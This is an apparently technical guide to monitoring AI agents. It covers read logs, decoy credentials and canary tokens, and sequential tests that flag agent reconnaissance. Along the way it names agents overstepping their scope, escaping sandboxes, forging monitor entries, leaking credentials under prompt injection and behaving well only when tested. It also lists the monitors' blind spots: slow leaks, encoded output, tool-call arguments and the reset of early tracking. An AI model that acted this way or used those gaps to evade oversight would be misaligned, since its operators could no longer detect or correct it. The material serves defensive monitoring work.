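A keyed hash, such as HMAC, prevents this. It mixes a secret key into the calculation, so someone who has only the log cannot test a guess, while identical contents still give identical hashes. The usual alternative is a salt, a random value stored next to each hash. A salt slows down an attacker cracking many entries at once, but the attacker can still test guesses against any single entry, and two reads of the same file no longer match. The HMAC key must be stored apart from the log and out of the agent's reach, so a recorder running under the agent's account shouldn't do the hashing.

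A redacted log keeps the text an agent read but removes whatever looks like a secret. An investigator can then read the instructions the agent found on a web page even if the page is gone. But redaction software mostly recognises secrets by their form. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a masking step that removes API keys of known formats, bearer tokens, credentials inside web addresses, and the values of variables whose names suggest a secret. Such a filter would miss a door code in meeting notes or a diagnosis in an email. An operator can test for this by having an agent read fake secrets of each kind and then searching the log for them.

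Full content leaves the fewest questions open, but it makes the log as sensitive as the most sensitive thing any agent has opened.

| Later question | Names | Names and keyed hashes | Redacted content | Full content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did any session open this file? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did two sessions read identical text? | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Did the web page contain hidden instructions? | No | Only if someone has a copy of the page | Usually | Yes |
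| Which password must the owner change? | Only if the original survives | Only if the original survives | Its kind and location, but not its value | Yes |
| Whose personal data did the agent see? | Only if the original survives | Only if the original survives | Often unclear, if redaction removed the names | Yes |

An operator can log different kinds of reads in different levels of detail. Names and keyed hashes suit internal files that have their own version history. Redacted text is worth keeping for web pages and the results of outside tools, which can change or disappear and are the most likely sources of hidden instructions. Keeping full text is hard to justify except for a short period or for an unusually risky agent.

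### A detector that collects very little

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without approval) on company Windows laptops. Once an hour it examines running processes, network connections, settings and installed software. If it finds a variable that holds an API key, it records the variable's name but never its value. It keeps only the host name of a configured model address. It records when an agent's history folder last changed but doesn't open the files inside. The program loads some processes' settings into memory to filter them, so it briefly handles secrets, but it doesn't store or send them.

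This was enough to find most of the agents in a small test. Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads five times each. The detector found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. The test was favourable because the scans came seconds after each agent started and the developers had already corrected two rules after earlier runs. The detector reported an agent with an intermittent connection in 15 of 40 scans made at random moments.

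The detector misses some things because it collects so little data. It doesn't record the key's value, so a company can't tell whether two laptops share a key, or whether a leaked key came from one of its machines. The detector also missed an agent that reached its model through an unfamiliar relay server. The relay's address was in the agent's source code, but the detector doesn't read file contents.

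The detector also missed some agents for reasons unrelated to privacy. One agent ran for only five seconds, between scans. Another ran inside Windows Subsystem for Linux, a virtual machine whose processes the host cannot list. The detector never shows what an agent has read, so it can't replace a read log, but an operator can use it to find which machines need one.

### Who may open the log, and for how long

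Anyone who can read a full-content log can bypass the access controls on everything in it. For example, a reviewer could look up a colleague's salary without leaving a trace in the payroll system. Routine reviewers should therefore work from names and hashes. The content belongs in a separate store that only a named investigator can open, for a stated session, with each opening recorded. If the reviewer is a language model, its transcripts will also contain the secrets and need the same restrictions.

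The agent itself should have no access to the read log. An easy mistake is to send the log to the monitoring platform that agents already query when they debug software, which lets them read everything other sessions have seen.

The agent could also forge entries. Canale and Soulis warn that any process running as the user can write events in their detector's name, and an agent normally runs as the user. They advise the central log system to accept scan results only if they carry the identifier of SYSTEM, a privileged Windows account. Only SYSTEM and administrators can write to the detector's report folder. The installer recreates that folder in case an ordinary user has already created it. Every scan also writes a summary, so a missing summary shows that someone has removed or broken the detector.

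Different parts of the log can be kept for different lengths of time. A few weeks of content may be enough to investigate most alarms, with an option to keep a session longer once an investigation begins. Names and hashes should be kept longer because intrusions are often discovered late. In the Storm-0558 case, investigators were unsure when the intrusion had begun because logs were kept for only 30 days.

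Deletion has to include backups and the collector's copies. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that most mid-sized companies have a retention policy but often cannot prove that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A quick way to check is to request the log of one named session from five months ago.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) and AI for listed uses such as remote biometric identification and recruitment (Annex III). An ordinary coding agent usually isn't high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably is.

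The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the system's provider and by the deployer, which uses it. Article 12 calls for traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, but doesn't mention file reads or specify how much content to keep. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* describes a draft standard, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, meant to give more concrete guidance.

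The rule is much more specific for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a watchlist. At a minimum, these systems must be able to log:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

This is close to a read log with two levels of content. For the database, the minimum is to log only its name. The content of an input must be logged only if it produced a match, so the system doesn't have to log the face of a passer-by who matched nobody.

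Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces the retention rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* has the rule for deployers. Providers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other EU or national law can set a different period, and both articles mention data-protection law in particular. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law already requires.

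None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and to products under Annex I from August 2, 2028.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The amendment also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for Annex I products where other product law gives equivalent protection.

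### Health records in the United States

The US Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, has been in force for years and applies to healthcare organisations and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Its text, in the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in any information system that contains or uses electronic health information. This is the audit-control standard. The rule defines access to include the ability to read, and it separately requires organisations to review audit logs and access reports regularly. A hospital that collects a log and never looks at it doesn't comply. (Hospitals log far more accesses than staff can check by hand, and some have automated part of the work.)

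The rule covers agents too, since it allows access only to "persons or software programs" that have access rights. The *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) from HHS, the US health department, also describes audit trails as records of what both users and application processes do. The rule also requires a unique name or number for identifying and tracking each user. If an agent works through a nurse's login, the log attributes its reads to the nurse.

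The audit-control standard doesn't list the fields a log must contain or set its own retention period. US standards for health-record technology, also in the eCFR, are more detailed about disclosures for treatment, payment and healthcare operations. They require a record of the date, time, patient and user, along with a description of the disclosure, but they don't require a copy of the medical record. A read log that included patients' records would itself be a system containing health information, so the hospital would have to restrict access to the log and record who opens it.

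### When the log also describes the user

Most of an agent's reads follow from something its user asked for, so the log shows when the user started work, which project they worked on, when they took a break and whom they asked the agent to look up. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that even their hourly findings, which contain no prompts or file contents, add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent, and a read log is far more detailed than those findings.

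In the EU, the GDPR, the general data-protection law, applies to such a log. Canale and Soulis set out what an employer needs:

- **A legal basis.** This is typically the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems, which public authorities cannot rely on when performing their tasks. Consent rarely works because employees are seldom free to refuse.
- **Data minimisation.** The data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose.
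- **Information.** Employees must learn about the collection when it happens.
- **An impact assessment**, if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. Canale and Soulis advise employers to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop needs one, and the case is stronger for a log of every read.

French law also requires employers to tell staff about a monitoring device before using it, and companies with at least 50 employees must consult their works council. The AI Act does not override these limits. As amended, it leaves the GDPR in force, with narrow exceptions that do not concern logging. It also lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 26 will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before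 using a high-risk system at work.

Employees can reasonably object that a log justified as a way to monitor agents will end up being used to monitor staff. A manager who can query the log could compare how long two people took over the same task, and a promise not to do so is weak protection. Customers can also object to full-content logs, which make another copy of their data for a purpose they may never have heard of.

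But the same customers may need the log. If an agent opens the wrong person's file, the company needs a record of the read to find and warn that person. HIPAA requires audit controls for a similar reason, since a hospital that doesn't record access to patient files has little chance of noticing snooping.

Much of this conflict is about how much the log records and who can see it, rather than whether to log at all. The company can record that a session opened a customer's file without storing the file's contents in the log or showing a manager who ran the session. The operator can replace user names with codes, store the table that links them separately, and let an investigator look up a name only after an alarm. The log still counts as personal data under the GDPR, and a path such as `/home/maria/` identifies the user anyway unless the recorder shortens it.

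A new code for every session gives employees the most privacy, but it prevents a reviewer from noticing that one person has misused agents in twenty different sessions. A permanent code for each user makes that pattern visible, but the longer a code stays the same, the easier it is for colleagues to work out whose it is. Changing the codes every month or so is a workable compromise, provided investigators keep the old tables linking codes to users for as long as they keep the log.

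## Planting decoys that no task requires

Most entries in a read log are hard to interpret because an agent can have a good reason to open almost any real file. An operator can make some reads stand out by planting decoys, which are files, credentials, records or services that no legitimate task needs. Decoys also avoid some of the privacy problems of a full log, since they contain nobody's data.

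### From minting to alert

A canary token is a decoy that raises an alert when someone opens or uses it. Security people also call decoys honeytokens. Zeltser, in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, explains how to make one with Canarytokens, a free service from the security company Thinkst. For a fake Amazon Web Services (AWS) key, the steps are:

1. The operator picks the token type and gives an email address or webhook for alerts.
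2. The service mints an access key and secret that look normal but belong to an AWS account Thinkst watches.
3. The operator saves the key somewhere plausible, such as `~/.aws/credentials.legacy`.
4. If someone tries the key, AWS records the attempt in its CloudTrail log.
5. Thinkst's service finds the entry and sends the operator an alert with details such as the time and the source address.

The last step can take between 2 and 30 minutes.

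Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, caught a real intruder with a decoy AWS key. On April 26, 2025, an attacker used a vulnerable GitHub workflow to steal secrets from the company's repositories. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how the company had planted fake AWS keys among the real secrets. The attacker ran TruffleHog, a tool that finds credentials and checks whether they work. TruffleHog sent AWS a request to identify the owner of one of the fake keys, which set off an alert in the company's Slack. The alert showed where the attacker had got in, and the company contained the intrusion within minutes. It found no changes to its code and no access to production systems or customer data.

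Grafana Labs got its alert because the attacker tried the key. If the attacker had only read it, nothing would have happened. Decoys differ a lot in this respect:

| Decoy | What sets off the alert | Does reading the text set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS key | Someone submits the key to AWS | No |
| Fake database host name | A program looks the name up | No |
| Web address in a document | Someone requests the address | Only if the reader follows the link |
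| Word document | Word opens it and fetches a hidden address | Not if an agent extracts the text with a script |
| Any file, plus an alert rule on the read log | A process opens the file | Yes |

The decoy in the last row is the easiest for anyone who already records reads at the operating-system level, since one auditd rule can watch the file. The rule has to exclude backup software, virus scanners and search indexers, which open everything.

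An alert triggered when someone uses a decoy key may come too late to protect the real keys stored beside it. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) reports that a thief took 53 canary AWS keys from a group of decoy servers over six days and tried them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. After an alert, the operator should assume that the neighbouring keys have leaked too and replace them all.

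### Fake files, fake patients and fake passwords

In the winter of 1986–87, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who looked after computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, was following an intruder whose calls were too short to trace. Stoll filled a directory with invented documents about a missile-defence network. The intruder spent long enough reading them for engineers to trace the call to Hannover in West Germany. Months later, a stranger in Pittsburgh wrote to the laboratory asking for documents that Stoll had made up, so someone had evidently passed the text on.

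Lance Spitzner popularised the word honeytoken in 2003. One of Spitzner's examples was a hospital record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. No such patient exists, so a staff member who opens the record is probably snooping.

Brian Bowen, Salvatore Stolfo and colleagues at Columbia University studied decoy documents more systematically in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009). Their documents contained a beacon that contacted a server when someone opened the file, and a hidden marker that a sensor on the same machine could find. They wrote that a good decoy should be believable, enticing and easy to come across, that it should not get in the way of normal work, and that its owner should be able to tell it from a real file. The last property is hard to apply to agents, because the rightful user and the suspect are the same program.

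Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest applied the idea to stolen password databases in their 2013 paper on honeywords. For each account, the system stores *k* possible passwords, of which one is real and *k* − 1 are fake. A separate server knows which is which. A thief who cracks the whole list and can't tell them apart has to guess, and the chance of logging in with a fake is:

`P(detect) = (k − 1) / k`

If each account has 20 passwords and only one is real, a thief who picks one at random has a 95% chance of choosing a decoy. A thief who tries this on two accounts has a 1 in 400 chance of choosing the real password both times.

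### How likely an agent is to meet a decoy

A similar calculation works for files. Suppose a workspace has *N* files, *d* of them decoys, and an agent opens *n* files at random. The chance that it opens at least one decoy is

`P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)`

where *C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 5 decoys among 200 files and an agent that opens 20:

`P = 1 − (195/200 × 194/199 × … × 176/181) ≈ 0.41`

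So the agent misses every decoy more often than not. Now suppose the workspace has 15 files that look like credentials, 5 of them decoys, and an agent tries the contents of 3:

`P = 1 − (10/15 × 9/14 × 8/13) ≈ 0.74`

The number of decoys is the same, but they make up a third of the things this agent is interested in. The operator would need 13 decoys among the 200 files to reach 74% in the first case.

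The second event is also much stronger evidence. Coding agents constantly run recursive searches, such as `grep -r` for the name of a function, and each search opens all 200 files, including the 5 decoys. An alert on every opened decoy would mostly report honest work. Using a credential takes more than a search, because the agent has to pick it out and submit it to some service.

Even a used credential can have an innocent explanation. If a developer asks an agent to check a repository for leaked keys that still work, the agent may test each one, as TruffleHog did for Grafana's attacker. To interpret the alert, the operator also needs to know what task the agent was given.

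Both calculations assume a random choice, but agents choose by name and context. An agent looking for access will open a decoy called `prod_admin_keys.txt` more often than chance predicts, and one in a folder of old holiday photos less often.

### Designing decoys for agents

An operator can plant a different decoy for each kind of sensitive read: a canary key for credentials, an invented customer for other people's data, and a monitor configuration that the real monitor never loads for oversight files. A fake answer key can contain a few distinctive wrong answers, such as a total of 4,817.32 where the correct one is 4,871.32. If 4,817.32 appears in the agent's submission, the agent almost certainly copied it. An alert that the agent opened the file is weaker evidence, because the agent might only have been running a search.

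Agents also choose from a list of tools, and some of the tools can be fake. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) added three, with names such as `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, to detect agents controlled by a prompt injection. The names are blatant so that an uncompromised agent never calls one by accident. In 485 runs of ordinary tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the system raised no false alarms. But the fake tools raised an alarm only 15 times in 512 attack runs with that model and 59 times with GPT-5-mini. A check against a list of approved recipients and addresses, which isn't a decoy, raised an alarm 120 and 127 times. Rassul and Rashid also planted five fake credentials, but these raised no alarms in the standard tests because the agents never browsed the files that contained them.

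Where a decoy is placed can matter more than what it is. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had an agent steal records from a mock service. The service had a real flaw, a debugging page that displayed its key. It also had decoys, including a backup file with a canary key. The agent took the real key from the debugging page and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

Ghifiardi then replaced the real key on the debugging page with a canary key. A second, smaller model used the canary in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service cut it off each time. In another 20 sessions, Ghifiardi closed the page instead. The agent stole nothing in those either, but only the decoy revealed who was attempting the theft. These were small models, and the task told them which pages to look at, so 19 out of 20 isn't an estimate of how often an agent would find such a decoy by itself.

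A decoy also has to look as if it belongs. According to *PHANTOM* (2026), real credentials differ from template-made fakes mainly in how closely they fit their organisation. If a company names its databases after rivers, a decoy for `db-prod-01` will look odd. Grafana Labs recommends a name like `AWS_API_CREDS` over `CANARY_TOKEN_AWS`. TruffleHog identifies Thinkst's free tokens without contacting AWS, so no alert goes out, and Grafana Labs therefore pays for a version that TruffleHog doesn't detect.

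Where possible, the launcher should create a new fake key for each session and record which session received it. If someone later tries the key, the operator can trace it to that session instead of having to investigate all 500 that opened a shared key. The source address in the alert often won't identify the session. In hrbrmstr's case, one of the stolen keys was first tried from a machine that had never contacted the decoy servers. The industrial security company Dragos used unique decoys on a much larger scale. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI providers, each with its own fake secrets, and found that attackers had used some of the secrets at three providers.

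Creating an AWS key for every short session may run into the provider's rate limits. A simpler option is a random string in the format of an internal password, stored in a table next to the session's ID. The company's login system can then raise an alert if anyone tries to use it. Grafana Labs uses one token for the whole organisation, to detect any broad theft, and one per repository, to show where a theft happened.

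Decoys should be placed where legitimate work won't trigger them. Zeltser suggests adding a fake MCP server with a canary address to an agent's configuration, then listing it under `disabledMcpjsonServers` so that Claude Code doesn't connect to it. Someone who steals the configuration may ignore that setting. Web addresses in documentation cause the most false alarms, because people click on them and build systems fetch them. A fake key shouldn't go into any file that a program loads at startup, because the program may try to use it.

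Before relying on these decoys, the operator should trigger a few on purpose and run a day's ordinary tasks to see which ones fire.

### Fake credentials in the context window

Many agents have real credentials in the context window, next to emails and web pages written by strangers. A prompt injection in one of those emails or pages can tell the agent to reveal the credentials. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, put fake credentials in the window and keep the real ones in a separate store that only the tool-running software uses. A detector scans the agent's output for the fakes.

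The fakes need to resemble real credentials without revealing any. For each format, Chauhan and Revankar count how often each character follows another in a set of real examples. They add random noise to the counts, which limits how much any one real key can influence the result, and then generate new strings from the noisy counts.

If the window contains *m* real credentials and *k* fakes, and an attacker gets the agent to reveal one at random, the chance of detection is

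`P(detect) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)`

where *β* is the detector's miss rate. With 2 real credentials, 8 fakes and a miss rate of 1%, this gives 0.8 × 0.99, or 79%. With one real credential and a perfect detector, it reduces to the honeyword formula. If there are no real credentials in the window, detection rises to 99%, which is a good reason to keep them out. The formula fails if the surrounding text shows which key is the real one, because the attacker no longer has to guess.

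In a small test, the detector caught 99% of outputs that contained a fake. Against a mix of published prompt-injection attacks, it caught only 30%, with no false alarms. Some attacks never reveal a fake, and others have the agent encode the text first. Adding a filter on incoming text raised detection to 82%, but with false alarms on 15% of harmless prompts. Chauhan and Revankar's full system also reads the model's internal activations, which requires access to the model's weights. It caught 94% of attacks, with false alarms on 1.8% of harmless prompts.

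Fake credentials were almost useless against slow leaks. In 50 invented conversations where the attacker extracted a secret a little at a time, fake credentials caught the leak in 6% of them. A monitor that added up the estimated leakage over the whole conversation caught it in 90%.

The detector also ignores the arguments of tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot, since agents mostly use credentials in tool calls rather than in messages. An operator can fix this with a hook that searches each call for the fake strings before the harness runs it. This check would also catch an agent that decides to try a planted key without prompting from an attacker.

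### Documents that raise an alarm at the AI service

A beacon in a document stops working once someone copies the text out. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) hide a mark in the text itself and check for it when the text reaches an AI service. They compute the mark, a 128-bit code, from the file's identifier and a secret key using HMAC, a keyed hash.

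They have two ways of hiding it. In an existing document, they replace some spaces and letters with look-alikes and insert characters of zero width. For a new decoy, the small language model GPT-2 writes the text, and its choice of words encodes the mark. A filter extracts any mark and checks it against a list before the text reaches the main model. Raz and colleagues tested 100 documents of each kind:

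| What happened to the text first | Marks recovered, existing document | Marks recovered, generated decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, line wrapping, smart quotes | 100% | 99% |
| Standard clean-up of spaces and characters | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of unusual characters | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The filter never reported a match in 800 attempts to decode unmarked documents. Checking for a marked existing document takes less than a millisecond, and checking for a generated decoy takes about a fifth of a second.

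Raz and colleagues also ran a ransomware program that sends a victim's files to a language model to find out which are worth ransoming. The simulated file share had 288 files. Ten looked sensitive, and two of those ten were decoys. Without the filter, the program finished its attack in about three minutes. They ran it twice with the filter, once for each type of mark. Both times, the filter detected a decoy as soon as the program submitted it and blocked all further requests before the program had encrypted anything.

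The program picked ten files to examine based on their names, and the decoys had names like `Crypto_Wallet_Seed_Phrase.txt`. If it had picked ten files at random, the chance of hitting either decoy would have been 6.8%.

This method works against outsiders only if their AI service agrees to run the filter, and it does nothing against a model on the attacker's own machine. An operator monitoring its own agents can avoid both problems by running the filter on the gateway between the harness and the model. A marked document will then set off an alert when its text enters the context window, whichever tool fetched it. A `grep` that prints one matching line won't set it off, so ordinary searches should cause fewer false alarms than with an alert on every opened file.

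### Tests on attacking agents

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) is the best-known study of decoys against AI attackers. The researchers tested decoys on 11 practice machines against PentestGPT, an automated hacking tool, using GPT-4o as its model. They planted ten pieces of false information on each machine, including fake credentials, fake web directories and false reports of vulnerabilities. PentestGPT attacked each machine three times with the decoys in place and three times without them. It never found a way in when the decoys were present.

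The 100% result overstates the decoys' effect, because PentestGPT also failed to break into 4 of the 11 machines without them. Most of the planted text was also meant to mislead or stall the attacker, so the result measures how many attacks were stopped, not how many raised an alert. The models in the study all date from 2024.

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put special characters into a decoy password so that a person and a language model copy it differently. If someone later enters the password, monitors could tell from the version used whether a person or a model read the file, even if the agent shares an engineer's account.

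Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes Agent Provocateur, a decoy that Thinkst now sells specifically for catching agents. It is a web server that sits on a company's network and offers to help any agent that contacts it. When an agent replies, the server raises an alert, then asks questions such as which systems the agent plans to attack next. The operator can also leave breadcrumbs, which are text files on a shared drive or wiki that point to the server. In Thinkst's test on its own practice networks, agents set off the decoy 100% of the time, but Thinkst doesn't give the number of runs or a false-alarm rate. The agents' answers are also unreliable. One agent made up the SSH key it was asked for.

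Tracebit, another company that sells decoys, reported a similar result in *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*. The company ran an AI attack framework 59 times in AWS, and every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. In a larger study, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the security company Horizon3 analysed 10,962 decisions by 21 models and concluded that AI attackers fall for deception more often than people do.

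All these agents had orders to attack something, so they looked for credentials. An agent that is fixing a test has much less reason to look for them, so a decoy will catch it less often, even if it sometimes overreaches. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) is closer to the operator's problem, because it combines honeytokens with what the company calls inference hooks to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or leave their sandbox. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* that the honeytokens would have interrupted 93% of escapes in a replay of earlier tests. Those tests used deliberately weak setups, so the figure may not carry over to a well-secured one.

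A model may also recognise a decoy and leave it alone, so an untouched decoy is not good evidence that an agent is behaving well.

### Deceiving your own agents

Few people object to deceiving an intruder, but operators who plant decoys for their own agents are deceiving software that they also expect to rely on what it reads, and the deception can backfire.

In one run of Ghifiardi's study, an agent with a legitimate job had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page anyway, chose the "leaked" key there over its own, and lost its access. That was poor judgement, and an operator would want to know about it. But the agent had no plan to steal anything, and without the bait it might have finished its job with the right key. Ghifiardi recommends treating such an alert as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with a reversible measure such as the experiment's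 15-minute block.

In the longer term, if transcripts full of decoys end up in training data, a model may learn to treat any convenient password as a test. It might then behave well only when it suspects a test, or fail to report a real leaked key because it assumes the key is a decoy. AI companies also have reason to use decoys carefully because they want their models to believe them when it matters. Anthropic's constitution for Claude states that the company cares about being honest with the model but has to balance this against testing it in artificial scenarios.

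One way to limit the damage is to announce the decoys without giving their locations. Before Grafana Labs told its staff about its decoy tokens, several employees set them off just by looking around. The company advises that keeping tokens secret catches more insiders but causes more false alarms, while announcing them reduces both and may tip off an attacker. For agents, the announcement can be a line in the instructions saying that the workspace contains monitored decoy credentials and that the agent should use only the credentials its task names. The line will probably deter some misuse that a secret decoy would have caught, but an agent that still uses a decoy has broken an explicit rule, which makes the alert easier to interpret.

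The operator can also choose decoys that involve less lying. Planting an unused account with a password requires no false statement, unlike a note from "IT" that asks the agent to log in with that password. Instruction files are the worst place for a trap. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes how the Linux project NetworkManager uses its `AGENTS.md` file to tell coding agents to put the word "biblioklept" in anything they write to the project. Automated checks then look for the word to identify machine-written contributions. This works because agents follow the file, and it is a reasonable way to handle strangers' agents. But an operator's own agents get their real orders from the same kind of file, and the operator needs them to trust it.

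Agents need a way to report suspicious credentials, and the operator should count these reports as successes. An agent that finds a planted key, doesn't use it and tells its user has done what a good employee would do.

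## Detecting reconnaissance in a sequence of reads

An agent can explore much of a network without touching a decoy or opening anything that looks sensitive by itself, so a monitor that checks each read separately will miss the pattern. Suppose an agent with the leap-year task lists the user's home folder, looks for AWS and Kubernetes key files that don't exist, asks the cloud service what its account may do, and then tries the database port on two machines. A developer could explain any one of these steps, but not all of them as part of fixing a date bug. The agent has moved from files to permissions to the network, covered places unrelated to the task, and kept guessing at things that weren't there.

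### Four ATT&CK tactics that consist mostly of reading

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' behavior, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques under tactics, meaning the attacker's immediate goals. Four of the tactics are largely about reading:

| Tactic | Attacker's goal | What an agent might do | An innocent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learn about a target before getting in | Look up a company's staff and scan its public servers | Market research |
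| Discovery | Learn what is there after getting in | List folders, processes, open ports and its own permissions | The start of almost any coding task |
| Credential access | Obtain passwords, keys or tokens | Search the disk for private keys, or request a token from the metadata service | Repairing a broken login |
| Collection | Gather the data the attacker came for | Open every file in a customer folder | Preparing a customer report |

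An operator's agent starts with legitimate access, so most of what people call its reconnaissance falls under discovery in ATT&CK. Discovery alone is weak evidence because honest agents do so much of it. It is much harder to explain as honest work when the agent then searches for credentials and reads in bulk the data they unlock.

Google applies rules of this kind to agents that customers run on its cloud. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists several that bear on reading, all still in preview:

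| Trigger | Default severity |
|---|---|
| The agent scans ports, the behavior that also set off an alert at OpenAI | Low |
| The agent's account looks up its own roles and permissions | Low if authorised, high if not |
| The agent's account makes an unauthorised call to an outside project | Low |
| The agent fetches an account token from the metadata server | Low |
| The agent's account repeatedly gets "permission denied" across several services | Medium |
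| The agent runs a tool that surveys its surroundings, such as network settings, running processes or mounted disks | Medium |

Other rules detect commands that search for private keys, passwords or Google Cloud credentials.

The severities are mostly low, which makes sense because an honest agent could trigger any of these rules. For the survey-tool alert, Google Cloud advises customers to look for other findings on the same agent from around the same time, which could distinguish an attack from a failure to follow good practice, so an analyst still has to piece together the sequence.

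The rules also have gaps. The "permission denied" rule uses the administrative activity log and counts only attempted changes, so an agent could be refused forty reads without triggering it. The rule on an agent looking up its own permissions needs data access logs, which customers often have to turn on. The process that collects runtime events can take a minute to start, so a short session may end before collection begins. It also stores nothing unless it identifies an incident, so it can't serve as a read log.

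### The sequential test for port scans

In a port scan, an outsider tries many addresses on a network to find machines that respond. Early detectors counted the addresses each source contacted. Snort, a widely used detector, by default flagged any source that contacted 5 addresses within 60 seconds. Such a limit can miss slow scans and may flag legitimate web crawlers.

Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used failures instead. A scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use and therefore misses often, while legitimate visitors usually know where they are going. Their test can be applied to an agent's lookups, meaning attempts to open a file, reach a host or query a table. After each lookup, the monitor updates a ratio:

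`Λ = P(results so far | reconnaissance) / P(results so far | benign)`

If the lookups are independent, each one contributes a separate factor to this ratio. Suppose benign lookups succeed 80% of the time and reconnaissance lookups 20%. Then:

`failure: 0.8 / 0.2 = 4`

`success: 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4`

Each failure multiplies the odds of reconnaissance by 4, and each success divides them by 4.

The alarm threshold follows from the error rates the operator will accept. Take every possible sequence of results that ends in an alarm at threshold *A*. By definition, each such sequence is at least *A* times as likely under reconnaissance as under benign work. Adding them all up gives

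`P(alarm | reconnaissance) ≥ A × P(alarm | benign)`

With a 99% detection target and a 1% false-alarm target, Jung and colleagues would set *A* to 0.99/0.01, or 99. The chance of an alarm on a benign session is then at most 1/99, slightly above the 1% target. The same reasoning gives a lower threshold of 0.01/0.99, or 1/99, at which the test accepts the visitor as benign.

Three straight failures bring the ratio to 64, and a fourth brings it to 256, which raises the alarm. Because a success cancels a failure, the alarm really depends on how far failures outnumber successes:

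| Benign success rate | Reconnaissance success rate | Effect of one failure on the odds | Failures minus successes needed | Average lookups before a decision on real reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | × 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 60% | 40% | × 1.5 | 12 | 59 |

In the second row, eleven extra failures give a ratio of 86 and twelve give 130. The test still works when the two kinds of lookup are this similar, but it needs so many failures that the agent may find what it is looking for before the test detects it.

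Jung and colleagues tried the test on a day's traffic from each of two research laboratories. It caught all 129 scanners that the laboratories' existing detector had flagged, after they had tried an average of about four addresses. The existing detector needed more than 20. The test wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently benign visitors at one laboratory, 29 of them web crawlers and proxies, and none of 96 at the other. It also flagged 893 of 928 further visitors that the researchers suspected of scanning. This is weaker evidence, because they had mostly identified these suspects by their failed connections, and they acknowledge that the argument is nearly circular.

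### Adapting the test to an agent

The original test stops tracking a visitor once it has accepted that visitor as benign. An agent could therefore escape all further tracking by successfully opening four ordinary project files, which most agents do in the first minute. A better version keeps the ratio at 1 or above, so early successes can't offset later failures. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

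However, a long session has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of an honest agent's lookups has an independent 20% chance of failing, a lead of four failures will occur about once every 560 lookups. Elastic's hooks logged roughly 200 events per machine per day on 1,100 machines. If all of those were lookups, the company would get about 390 false alarms a day. Requiring a lead of eight reduces this to one or two a day, and real reconnaissance still raises the alarm, though after about 13 lookups instead of 6.

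The operator also has to decide what counts as a failure. Missing files, refused permissions and closed ports are reasonable choices. A text search with no matches is weaker evidence of reconnaissance, since agents often search for functions that turn out not to exist. Jung and colleagues suggest treating unanswered and rejected connections differently, and an operator could estimate separate rates for "not found" and "permission denied". Jung and colleagues also count only the first attempt at each address, which suits agents too, because an agent that retries the same broken path five times isn't exploring.

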